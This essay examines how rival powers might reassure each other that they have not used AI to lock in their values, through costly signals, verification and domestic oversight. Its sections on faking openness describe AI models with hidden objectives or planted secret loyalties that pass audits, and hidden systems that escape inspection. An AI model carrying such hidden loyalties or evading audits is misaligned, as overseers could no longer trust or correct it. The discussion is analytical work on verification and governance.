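# Costly signals and reciprocal transparency between rival powers when the absence of AI lock-in cannot be proven

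## Why a power cannot prove that it has not locked in its values

In writing on the long-run effects of AI, lock-in means that an actor has used AI systems or institutions to fix its values or its rule so firmly that nobody can change them in practice. Rival states have reason to fear it in each other. A government that expects its competitor to stay open to argument, elections or a change of leadership can bargain and wait, but it has much less reason to do either if it thinks the competitor has already settled the future in its own favour. Yet a state that has not locked anything in cannot prove it. Even if it opens its laboratories and publishes its laws, a suspicious rival can still reply that the lock-in lies somewhere else. Two kinds of voluntary measure remain: costly signals, which are actions that a dishonest state would lose too much by copying, and reciprocal transparency, in which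 each side discloses a little in return for the other doing the same.

### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most thorough treatment of lock-in. They first circulated it in 2022, and Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it in 2023. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain moment if there was notable uncertainty before that moment about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. In a later interview, quoted in the LessWrong post *what is lock in*, Finnveden said more plainly that a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

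An older definition, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), counts something as locked in if it has become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because it depends on who has the ability to make the change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill adds a related objection, that a test of impossibility misses rulers who could revise their views but never will, who are among the central cases of lock-in. He adopts the 2022 definition, with the caveat that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects of early choices.

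Inspectors can locate and weigh a warhead, but they cannot directly observe lock-in, which is a fact about what a society will probably do for a very long time. Finnveden and his co-authors think it may be good for an institution to withstand everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection, so stability by itself is not the problem. An honest power (a state that has not locked in its values and does not intend to) may well have an old and rigid constitution, but it has to show that the routes by which its values could change still work.

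MacAskill's essay gives a hypothetical example of values locked in through an AI model. If Stalin had been able to train an AGI in the 1950s that closely imitated his personality, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

MacAskill's example of institutional lock-in is a constitution enforced by AI. A dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then put military and police systems under that AGI's authority, store copies of the AGI's weights (the trained numbers that determine a model's behaviour) in several places, and occasionally reload the original to check whether its working successors had drifted. He compares this last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

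Regimes of the past had no such means. Foreign armies ended some of them, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Others changed course when a leader died, or fell when soldiers declined to defend them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that a regime can hardly ensure that human supporters stay loyal, but could do so much more easily with AI supporters. All of this concerns feasibility, and it assumes that somebody learns how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* rates preventing drift as less certain to succeed than storing values, though still more likely than not.

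*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) describes the "long reflection" as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. If one power had secretly locked in its values, it would defeat the purpose of that debate for everyone, because its conclusion would already be fixed and it could impose that conclusion on its share of the world, or on all of it, whatever the others came to think.

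Values can be locked in without a tyrant. In an interview reprinted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill called it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, since that too would close off options. Lock-in could also begin with a single country fixing its values at home, and the result would last if that country later became dominant or simply kept a stable share of global power.

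A suspicion of lock-in does damage even when it is false. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the fear that the United States might use advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. They do not claim that such an advantage is possible, but they worry that rivals who believe it is may resort to preventive war. A state suspected of locking in its values faces the same danger, so it has a self-interested reason to dispel the suspicion.

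### Why a clean inspection settles so little

Finding one locked-in system is enough to prove that a state has locked in its values, but the state cannot prove that it hasn't, however many of its systems pass inspection. A search that finds nothing is still evidence against lock-in, and the more likely the search was to find a locked-in system if one existed, the stronger that evidence is. But it cannot remove all doubt, and a government that suspects deceit will assume that the other side has put whatever it is hiding where the inspectors are not looking.

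*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into two parts. The paper considers rules on large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. First, a verifier must establish that the declared uses comply, meaning that the models and outputs came about as the state claims and that the models have the properties the rules require. Second, the verifier must establish that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for all the work done in known data centres and ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Success on one part is of little use without the other. For example, a rival that trusts every model it has seen must still be convinced that there are no others.

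Baker and his co-authors describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. They conclude that states could eventually become confident of compliance, although cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research advances considerably. The absence of lock-in is harder to verify. Part of any lock-in may lie in statutes and appointments, which checks on chips would not detect. The same working paper also points out that verifying that a model meets a technical rule does not establish whether the rule captures what people were worried about. A limit on computing power can at least be expressed as a number, but there is no agreed test for whether a state's values can still change.

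Better tools for reading models would help with the first half of the problem. MacAskill suggests that future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could let two countries verify a treaty that AI systems enforce. But such a treaty would require *all* military and police systems in both countries to adhere to it, and even a perfect reading of one model's weights gives no assurance about models that a country has not handed over.

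States signed arms control treaties without proof of compliance. They could tolerate some cheating because a few missiles beyond the agreed number would rarely upset the balance. They may be able to tolerate much less cheating over AI lock-in, because a state can make as many copies of a model's weights as it can store, and one hidden copy may be enough to restore the lock-in after every visible copy is gone. How much less depends on how much power a hidden system could exercise without chips, factories or soldiers to carry out its decisions, which nobody currently knows.

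Even a thorough inspection shows only what was true on the day it took place. Patell and Guest call one version of this the type shift problem. Standard models of signaling assume that a state's hidden characteristics stay fixed, but officials are replaced, and the aims of those who stay can change. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect American preferences to turn aggressive just as dominance comes within reach. A leader could sincerely promise openness this year and still be wrong about what the government will want in ten years.

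### Four ways to fake openness

A faker is a state that has locked in its values, or plans to, and pretends otherwise. It can keep up the pretence in four ways, separately or in combination.

A state may keep an *undisclosed system*. It shows visitors its well-known data centres and lets them test the models that run there, and everything they see is genuine. But it has trained a separate model at an unlisted site, and that model commands the security forces and will enforce the ruling party's programme no matter who formally governs.

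A power may instead give the system it puts on display a *hidden objective*, an aim or loyalty that tests do not reveal. For example, a state could hand over the model that runs its ministries, and the model could behave impartially through months of examination but side with one faction in a succession crisis. Inspection cannot be relied on to rule this out. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question small models mostly missed a planted loyalty, though this is far from showing that no audit could find one.

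Under *institutional entrenchment*, the models themselves may contain no lock-in, because it lies in laws, chains of command or personnel. For example, a council that appoints its own members might command an automated army whose AI systems have no secret loyalty and no political views. The systems carry out lawful orders, and by law those orders come from the council. Human soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, and that possibility once limited what such a council could do. Perfectly obedient machines remove that limit. An examiner who looks only at the machines will correctly report that they follow the law, but will miss the lock-in.

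*Later entrenchment* leaves nothing to find at the time of the check, because the state keeps its systems open and its elections real until rivals have relaxed, and only then locks in its values. Patell and Guest describe a parallel case in which an aggressive state feigns restraint until it has a decisive advantage, then breaks its word.

Later entrenchment can happen without a plan. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, published by Forethought, describes a "lock-in escape velocity" at which leaders who can secure themselves for ten years use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. The point of no return may come well before any machinery for permanent rule exists, so inspectors who look for that machinery in the first decade will not find it. Honest powers also become harder to distinguish from fakers, since a government may go from one to the other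 without having lied to anybody.

### From proof to signals

If a power cannot prove that it has not locked in its values, a rival can still look for evidence in its conduct. Economists and scholars of international relations study this kind of inference with signaling games, and the sale of a used car shows how they work.

The seller of a used car knows whether its gearbox is sound, but the buyer does not. In signaling theory, the seller is the *sender*, the buyer is the *receiver*, and the hidden fact that the receiver wants to know about the sender is the sender's *type*, which here is either the owner of a good car or the owner of a bad one. The seller's claim that the car runs beautifully is *cheap talk*, a statement that costs both types nothing, so the buyer rightly ignores it. Suppose the seller then offers a warranty that covers all repairs for the next two years. Someone with a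 sound car expects to pay little under the warranty, while someone with a failing gearbox expects to pay a great deal. The warranty is therefore a *costly signal*, an action that informs the receiver because it would cost one type more than the other.

If only owners of good cars offer the warranty, the buyer learns which type of seller he faces. This is a *separating equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which the types act differently. If the warranty lasted only a week, owners of bad cars would risk offering it too, and the buyer could not tell the sellers apart. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which both types act alike. Pooling also occurs when the terms are so harsh that even owners of good cars refuse them, since nobody then offers the warranty and the buyer learns nothing from its absence. Whether a warranty separates the sellers depends on how its cost to each type compares with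 what that type gains from the sale.

Between states, the sender is the power under suspicion, the receiver is its rival, and the sender's type is either honest or faking. A speech that renounces lock-in is cheap talk. Patell and Guest give the mobilisation of troops in a crisis as a standard example of a costly signal, because a state that did not care about the dispute would hardly take on the expense. But mobilisation signals readiness to fight, and a power that wants others to believe it has not locked in its values needs to offer *reassurance*, a signal that its aims are compatible with the other side's.

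The comparison with the car fails in two ways. First, a buyer whose gearbox breaks can sue the seller, but no court has authority over rival powers, and a power that lied about lock-in may be too strong to punish by the time the others find out. Second, a sound gearbox does not become faulty because its owner changes his mind, whereas a power that has not locked in its values can later decide to do so.

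Signaling is much less demanding than proof because an honest power does not have to convince its rival completely. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, whether the other side is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to crush its competitors. Under that much uncertainty, a moderate gain in confidence may be enough to keep the rival from drastic action. To produce that gain, the honest power needs to take actions that a faker would not have taken.

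The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) that helps in judging which actions those are. What he called *signals* are statements or actions whose meaning rests on an understanding between the parties, such as a diplomatic note, and a deceiver can send them as readily as an honest state can. *Indices* are statements or actions that the observer believes to be tied to the fact itself. The car salesman's patter is a signal in Jervis's sense, and the reading on a mechanic's pressure gauge is an index. (His "signals" are thus close to cheap talk, and the costly signal of the economists has something of the index about it, because its price depends on the sender's type.)

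Jervis also warned that a deceiver who learns which indices an observer relies on will try to manipulate them. A car's odometer reading was a good index of wear until sellers learned to wind it back. A ruling party losing an election and leaving office is about the best political index of a state's openness. But it is evidence only about the year in which it happens, and a regime that controls both parties can stage it.

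## When a signal tells an honest power from a faker

A faker will copy a reassuring measure whenever it gains more from being believed than it loses by taking the measure. Increasing that loss may not deter the faker, because it may have more to gain from trust than an honest power has, and would then accept any loss the honest power would accept. It matters more when a state bears the loss and whether its later conduct changes the size of the loss.

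### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. With sunk costs, a state bears the cost immediately and cannot recover it, whatever it does later; with tied hands, it bears the cost only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these definitions combine two separate features, when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on later conduct, and that two of the four possible combinations had no name. Quek called them installment costs and reducible costs.

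| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A government builds an expensive test centre where foreign experts can examine its models |
| Installment | Later | No | It covers the centre's running costs every year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | It pledges in public never to use military AI to keep the ruling party in office, and will lose allies if it does |
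| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | It deposits a stock of AI chips in a neutral country and forfeits them if it breaks the pledge |

Many real measures mix these kinds. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep an installment cost. A state may stop paying installments, a weakness that sunk costs lack. A government that funds the test centre for two years and then closes it has spent rather little, so a wary rival will discount the later payments unless something else, such as a public pledge, backs them.

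Quek wrote about threats, where a state recovers a reducible cost by fighting. Bomb shelters, for example, save money and lives only if there is a war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea for reassurance, so that the state recovers the cost by leaving its rival alone.

### A game of restraint

Patell and Guest model all four kinds of cost in one game between two states. The sender is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage. It is either restrained, with nothing to gain from crushing its rival, or aggressive, with a good deal to gain. The rival knows only how likely each type is.

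The sender moves first and chooses a signal of size m, which may be zero. The rival observes m and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends. If it waits, the sender obtains its advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Each side gets a payoff of zero from peace and loses c in a war. If the sender uses its advantage, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c, and an aggressive sender gains V. Patell and Guest don't assign numbers to these quantities. For illustration, let c be 10, V be 20 and V_B be 50.

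Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, so the sender pays m whatever happens next. To separate the types, m must be an amount that a restrained sender will pay and an aggressive sender won't. The restrained sender pays to avoid a war in which it would lose c, so it pays only if m ≤ c, which here means at most 10. The aggressive sender avoids the same war and also collects V afterwards. It gets V − m by copying the signal and −c by refusing, so it refuses only if m ≥ V + c, which here means at least 30. If V is positive, no m satisfies both conditions. Installment costs fail for the same reason, which is that both types want to avoid a preventive war and the aggressive type gains more by avoiding it.

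With tied hands, only a sender that uses its advantage incurs the penalty m. An aggressive sender therefore leaves its advantage unused if V ≤ m, which here means a penalty of at least 20, and a restrained sender never incurs the penalty. Reducible costs lead to the same condition, because a sender that leaves its rival alone gets its deposit back. In both cases the two types send the same signal and then behave the same way, which makes this a pooling equilibrium, but the rival is safe.

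A penalty that large is hard to find. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a state that dominates the world need not care much what others think. Patell and Guest see more hope in reducible costs, because these take something material from the state whether or not anyone disapproves. But they warn that any deposit a government's own politicians would approve may be small compared with the gains from domination.

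Tied hands do separate the types in one special case. An aggressive sender would ordinarily rather copy the signal and leave its advantage unused than fight, because peace is worth 0 to it and war −10. But suppose it expects a loss r from leaving the advantage unused, perhaps because the rival would then build powerful AI of its own. It will refuse to signal only if war is at least as good for it as signalling and then either using the advantage or leaving it unused, which requires V ≤ m − c and c ≤ r. In the example, the penalty would have to reach 30 and r would have to reach 10. Only the restrained sender then signals, so the rival can tell the two apart, and it attacks the aggressive one. Separation here therefore means war with every aggressive sender, whereas pooling under a sufficient penalty keeps the peace with both types.

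All of this assumes that a restrained state stays restrained. Patell and Guest drop that assumption to model the type shift problem. Let p be the probability that a restrained sender turns aggressive before its advantage arrives. A rival that waits can expect to lose pV_B, and a rival that fights loses c, so it waits only if p ≤ c/V_B. With the numbers above, it tolerates a risk of up to 20%. If it would lose 200 instead of 50 under domination, it tolerates only 5%. The risk also accumulates, so a 2% chance each year that the sender turns aggressive comes to about 18% over ten years, and a 3% chance comes to about 26%, which exceeds even the 20% limit.

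The calculation rests on an unstated assumption that the signal stops restraining a government once that government turns aggressive. But a penalty above V would deter a newly aggressive government as well as one that was aggressive from the start. The danger therefore comes from future leaders who want domination more than anyone expected when the two sides agreed on the penalty.

### From restraint to lock-in

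Patell and Guest model the use of a decisive strategic advantage, not lock-in, and they neither make nor endorse the extension of their results to lock-in. That extension is easiest for later entrenchment, where the state has not yet chosen whether to lock in its values. There, "locks in its values" can replace "uses its advantage", and a large enough penalty may deter even a tempted government.

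Tied-hands signals come too late when a lock-in already exists, because they penalize a decision that the faker has already made. But a measure can damage an existing lock-in. Suppose a government whose ministries run on a secretly loyal model agrees to let an outside body retrain or replace that model. The loyalty may vanish even if nobody ever discovers it. An honest power that signs the same agreement has no such loyalty to lose, so the faker stands to lose more from the outset. Patell and Guest use "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that leaves a state unable to crush its rivals at all. A measure can deter a faker without going that far, as long as it destroys enough of what the faker is protecting.

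Two conditions put this together. Let K be what the measure costs any power that adopts it, and let B_H and B_F be the value of being trusted to an honest power and to a faker. An honest power adopts the measure if

K ≤ B_H.

A faker also runs a risk q of detection. If its rival detects the lock-in, the faker loses the trust it hoped for and pays a penalty P. Whether or not that happens, it loses D, the part of the lock-in's value that the measure destroys. The measure deters it if

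(1 − q)B_F ≤ K + qP + D.

The left side is the faker's expected gain from being trusted, and the right side is its expected loss. The measure distinguishes an honest power from a faker when both conditions hold.

The game of restraint suggests values for trust. A restrained sender that is trusted avoids a war that would cost it 10, so let B_H be 10. An aggressive sender that is trusted avoids the same war and can also collect 20, so let B_F be 30. Suppose that the measure costs 8 and the penalty is 10.

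| Measure | Faker's expected gain from trust | Faker's expected cost | Is the faker deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone (q = 0, D = 0) | 30 | 8 | No |
| 30% chance of detection (D = 0) | 21 | 11 | No |
| 30% chance of detection, and D = 12 | 21 | 23 | Yes |
| 55% chance of detection (D = 0) | 13.5 | 13.5 | Yes, just |

Cost alone falls far short of telling an honest power from a faker, and K cannot rise above 10 without driving the honest power away. Adding a 30% chance of detection is enough only if the measure also reduces the lock-in's value by 12. Without that reduction, the chance of detection would have to be at least 55%, which would be hard for inspectors to achieve against a state that has carefully hidden what they are looking for.

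The margin in the successful case is thin. If a faker expects to be too strong to punish by the time anyone finds out, P drops to zero and the measure fails by 21 to 20. If trust is worth 60 to the faker instead of 30, the measure falls short by 19. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real state, so the numbers are useful mainly for showing which changes matter.

Both q and D depend on how the faker is faking. If it has an undisclosed system, a measure that covers only the disclosed models doesn't affect that system, so D is zero and q is close to zero. A hidden objective is hard to detect but may not survive retraining by outsiders, so D can be large even when q is small. Only measures that change laws, appointments or the chain of command can weaken institutional entrenchment. If entrenchment comes later, there is nothing yet to detect or destroy, so the original game applies and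 the penalty must be larger than the prize.

### How much trust is enough

A rival does not know how much a faker values being trusted, so it cannot be sure that a measure has deterred every faker. It has to allow for some who adopt the measure and hope to avoid detection. How much, then, should its opinion of a power change when that power passes the check?

Suppose the rival initially thinks a power is equally likely to be honest or a faker. The power submits to a check that honest powers pass 95% of the time and fakers pass 40% of the time. If it passes, the chance that it is honest is 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40), or about 70%, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality raises this to about 85%, and passing a third raises it to about 93%. But if a faker that passes one check is bound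 to pass the other, for example because both cover only the declared data centres, the second check adds nothing and confidence stays at about 70%.

Whether 70% or 85% confidence is enough depends on what the rival stands to lose. In the game of restraint, the rival refrains from war if the chance of domination is at most c/V_B, or 20%, so it must be at least 80% confident that the other power is honest. It therefore needs two independent checks, since one gets it only to 70%. Even at 85%, it can accept only about a 6% chance that an honest power will later seek domination.

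Rivals can also take precautions less costly than war, and they need much more trust before they give these up. Suppose that an arms build-up costs the rival 1 and would fully protect it against domination, which would be a loss of 50. The rival will keep building as long as it thinks the chance of domination without the build-up is above 2%. Reassurance may therefore prevent a war long before it ends an arms race.

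The idea that trust has a threshold underlies an argument by Katzke and Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They hold that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is so dangerous even for the winner that each side would prefer mutual restraint to victory. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each side wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, so verification can be imperfect and still suffice. (Andrew Kydd's model of trust between states also turns on a threshold.)

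The argument depends heavily on its assumption about payoffs. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, a race between both sides is worth 2, and holding back while the other side races is worth −10. If racing alone is worth 6, the state should hold back once it is 75% confident that the other side will, which two of the checks above would achieve. If racing alone is worth 9, it needs to be 92% confident, which a third check would only just achieve. If racing alone is worth 11, no degree of confidence is enough, because the state prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

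A faker may well be in that last position, since it values locking in its own programme above an open future. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore bears on how much evidence an honest power needs before it relaxes, but gives no reason to expect a faker to comply. That reason still has to come from detection, penalties and damage to the lock-in itself.

Adding checks also raises the honest power's risk of a false alarm. If each check wrongly fails 5% of honest powers, about 10% fail at least one of two checks and about 14% fail at least one of three. Suppose that a power which fails any check loses the trust it sought and incurs the penalty of 10. With K at 8, the honest power should refuse once its risk of a false alarm exceeds 10%. It would barely accept two checks and would decline a third. A rival that insists on at least 92% confidence might therefore ask for more than an honest power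 is willing to give, and it would be wrong to treat the refusal as proof of guilt. One remedy is to investigate a failed check more closely before anyone imposes a penalty.

### Why reassurance is harder than threats

Scholars broadly agree that states can convince an adversary, though imperfectly, that they are willing to fight. But many doubt that states can convince one another of their good intentions. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares the two and finds three obstacles that hinder reassurance much more than threats.

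A rising state that is still weak has to behave well whatever it wants, because stronger states could stop its rise. Its good behaviour therefore shows little about what it will do once they can no longer stop it. In the early 2000s, as Yoder recounts, even a hostile China would have had good reason to cooperate with American-led institutions, since cooperation kept its economy growing and avoided containment. American observers knew this, which made it very hard for China to reassure them. A rising state's threats reveal more about its future behaviour, because a state that is ready to fight now will be readier still when it is stronger.

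Patell and Guest describe an extreme version of this for AI, which they call the power shift problem. A signal has to give information about what a state will be like after AI has freed it from most outside pressure. The incentives also weaken. If powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, a deposit that would hurt to lose today may be trivial by the time the state has to decide whether to forfeit it. In the deterrence condition, B_F grows while K and P stay the same.

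Honest states also have to give up more to reassure a rival than to threaten one. A leader who publicly vows to fight, and means it, loses nothing by making the vow, but there are few ways to show peaceful intent with so little sacrifice. A state that cuts its forces becomes weaker against its rival and against everyone else. Signing an arms control treaty is convincing only if the terms favour the other side, because a hostile state would also sign a treaty that favoured itself. Honest states therefore hold back and send weak signals, which fakers can also send. An AI power that opened its training sites to a rival would face this problem at once, because the access that reassures the rival might also help it steal the models or sabotage the machines.

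The remaining obstacle Yoder identifies is that one action can have several motives. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect national identity or a wish for natural resources, which matter little to the United States, or a plan to control trade routes, which matters a great deal. A state with hostile aims will point to the harmless motive, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans. States bargaining over a known dispute, by contrast, want the other side to know which issue they care about most, because that is where they hope for concessions. A power seeking lock-in would have plenty of harmless motives to point to. A government that keeps inspectors out of a military data centre can say it is protecting weapons designs, and an honest power might refuse inspection for that same reason.

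Yoder suggests that the receiver can help make reassurance possible. It can maintain limited containment however the rising state behaves, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending. This lowers B_F, but it also lowers B_H, which in the worked example can fall by only 2 before the measure stops being worth its cost to the honest power. The receiver can also withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state does with its new freedom. That test suits territorial disputes better than disputes over lock-in, where a bad result might be irreversible.

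### How receivers read a costly signal

The models assume that a rival works out what a measure costs each type and draws the right conclusion. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested the sunk-cost version of this assumption in three experiments in which one player tried to deter another with a threat. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a costly threat, as the theory predicts. But receivers were just as likely to give way to a free threat as to a costly one. Free threats deterred 51% of receivers in an online version and 56% in a laboratory at MIT.

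The costly threat in those games had a fairly low cost, 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, which may partly explain the result. In the later study of the four kinds of cost, Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat over disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10, and the answers were converted to a credibility score from 0 to 6. A high sunk cost raised the average score from 3.42 to 4.27, and a high tied-hands cost raised it from 4.45 to 4.91. Low costs of either kind did no better than none. Installment costs did not reliably improve on a costless threat at any level. Only reducible costs raised the score at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

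The results seem to favor deposits over token gestures. The finding that low costs add little is more reliable than the comparison between kinds of cost, because it rests on comparisons within each description. Threats that cost nothing should all have scored the same, but they scored from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on which kind of cost the text described, so wording alone moved opinion more than a high sunk cost did.

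Ordinary Americans also wouldn't be the ones judging a rival's AI measures. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon put similar questions to members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved these politicians thought a state was. How much they believed a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. There is some evidence that the public reads tied hands better than sunk costs, since Americans surveyed in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) expected a foreign leader to lose support at home after backing down from a threat.

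These experiments all concern threats. Kim also tested conciliatory gestures in *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents saw mobilising a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but they did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. If officials judge AI measures the same way, an honest power will get less credit for opening its systems than the sacrifice would justify, and a single refusal will count heavily against it.

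## Public commitments and domestic oversight

A state can reassure a rival with the least sacrifice by changing how it governs itself. It can promise in public never to lock in its values, publish the rules its AI systems follow, let its legislature examine secret programmes, or protect officials who report wrongdoing. None of these steps requires giving the rival a model or a data centre, so an honest state gives up little. But a dishonest state also gives up little unless somebody discovers its deceit and can still punish it. Lock-in threatens that ability to punish, because voters, judges and legislators lose their power over a government that no longer needs their consent.

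### Who would punish a broken pledge

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds of cost to AI. It counted policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test AI models as ways for a government to tie its hands. These measures tie a government's hands only if some audience punishes it for breaking its word. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost, and the evidence that it exists for promises of restraint is mixed.

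Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, asked 2,226 Americans about a president's response to one country's invasion of another. Some respondents read that the president had threatened to intervene, others that he had said the United States would stay out. He then either sent troops or did not. When he stayed out, 51% approved if he had promised to do so and 29% if he had threatened to intervene, so the empty threat lowered his approval by 22 points. When he sent troops, 53% approved if he had threatened to intervene and 41% if he had promised to stay out, so breaking that promise lowered his approval by only 12 points.

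Even that smaller penalty disappeared when respondents also read that new information showed intervention to be in the national interest and that military experts agreed. Approval of the president was then 51%, not statistically distinguishable from the 53% for keeping a threat. A government that wanted to entrench itself would surely claim to have new information too, perhaps about a plot or a foreign attack.

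The penalty may not be stable either. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022), and respondents again punished the empty threat but not the broken promise to stay out. Yoder expects penalties to be weak where the public distrusts the adversary. He also points out that these experiments describe short crises, whereas reassurance has to last for decades and survive changes of leader. Voters might punish a broken pledge against lock-in much more severely than a broken promise to stay out of a war, because lock-in would harm the voters themselves, but nobody appears to have tested this.

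Allies could also punish a breach. Yoder notes that they must matter to the state, disapprove of the breach and have an alternative to the alliance. An ally that depends on the state for its defence has no such alternative, and one that fears the same rival may welcome the breach.

Foreign observers notice when a state breaks its promises. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024. All read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, and half also learned that it departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint, so the comparison isolates the effect of the broken commitment. For China, this information lowered respondents' average willingness to believe future commitments by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share who said they were likely to believe them by 18 percentage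 points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell by only 0.16, and the 5-point drop in the share was not statistically significant.

This is encouraging for rivals, since the country that respondents already had reason to fear lost the most credibility. But respondents who learned of the broken commitment were not significantly less willing to work with either government. The clearest punishment Takei measured was the loss of credibility, which hurts a state only while it needs others to believe it.

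A record of keeping promises may help more than the promise itself. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), gave 1,028 Americans a scenario in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands and promises peaceful relations afterwards. They varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam for five years or had pressed for more. A good record raised belief in China's assurance by about 0.34 points on a five-point scale, while Chinese superiority lowered it by about 0.18. The good record had no detectable effect on belief in China's threats, so a state may be able to build a reputation for restraint without looking weak.

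In that scenario, a good record more than made up for greater power. But the scenario involved only a modest regional lead, and the experiment doesn't show that the same record would be enough for a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Takei also objects that the respondents who read about a broken deal read about bullying too, so part of the effect may come from China's aggression rather than from its breaking the deal.

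Takei and colleagues asked 1,404 Americans how a foreign public would react if its leader made an empty threat. Respondents expected the leader's approval to fall by 27 points in a democracy and 30 in a dictatorship, a difference that was not significant. If people judge promises of restraint in the same way, an authoritarian power's pledge need not look worthless from abroad. But disapproval matters only if the public can act on it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* identifies a free press and the rules for appointing or removing the executive as important determinants of audience costs, and these are among the first things a government would neutralise if it meant to stay in power permanently.

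A pledge therefore works best before the lock-in and in terms that let people recognise a breach early. A promise that command over military AI will lapse unless the legislature renews it every two years gives people a date on which to object, unlike "We will never lock in our values". A missed renewal would be visible while soldiers, judges and voters could still respond.

### Publishing how state AI systems should behave

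A specification sets out in writing how an AI system should act, including whose orders it should follow and which it should refuse. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, for its commercial models. A government could publish one for the models used in its ministries, police and armed forces. The specification might require these models to refuse any order to cancel an election, whoever gives it.

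The published specification makes some breaches easier to detect. If a tax office's model starts to favour members of the ruling party, citizens and journalists can compare its behaviour with the published rules, and a court can act on the difference if the specification has the force of law. Outsiders can't check military models this way because they rarely see them at work. An undisclosed system need not follow the specification, and a model with a hidden objective can follow it until a critical moment. A dishonest power can also copy an honest one's specification word for word with almost no effort.

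Specifications are more useful against institutional entrenchment, because even an accurate one can reveal it. In the earlier example of the self-appointing council, anyone who read the specification alongside the law would see that the army's AI systems answer only to the council. A rival should also check how the specification can be amended, because one that the government can rewrite overnight gives no assurance about next year, while one that no one can change may itself be a lock-in, like MacAskill's constitution enforced by AI, however admirable its contents.

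### A company that withdrew its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how competition can weaken a voluntary pledge. In earlier versions, the AI company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

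Anthropic reasoned that a developer that stops alone while less careful ones continue may leave the world less safe. It built the new policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Transformer, an AI policy publication, took a bleaker view in its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). That view has merit, because developers are most tempted to go ahead without safeguards in a close race, and a promise that lapses at that point gives little protection when people most wanted it.

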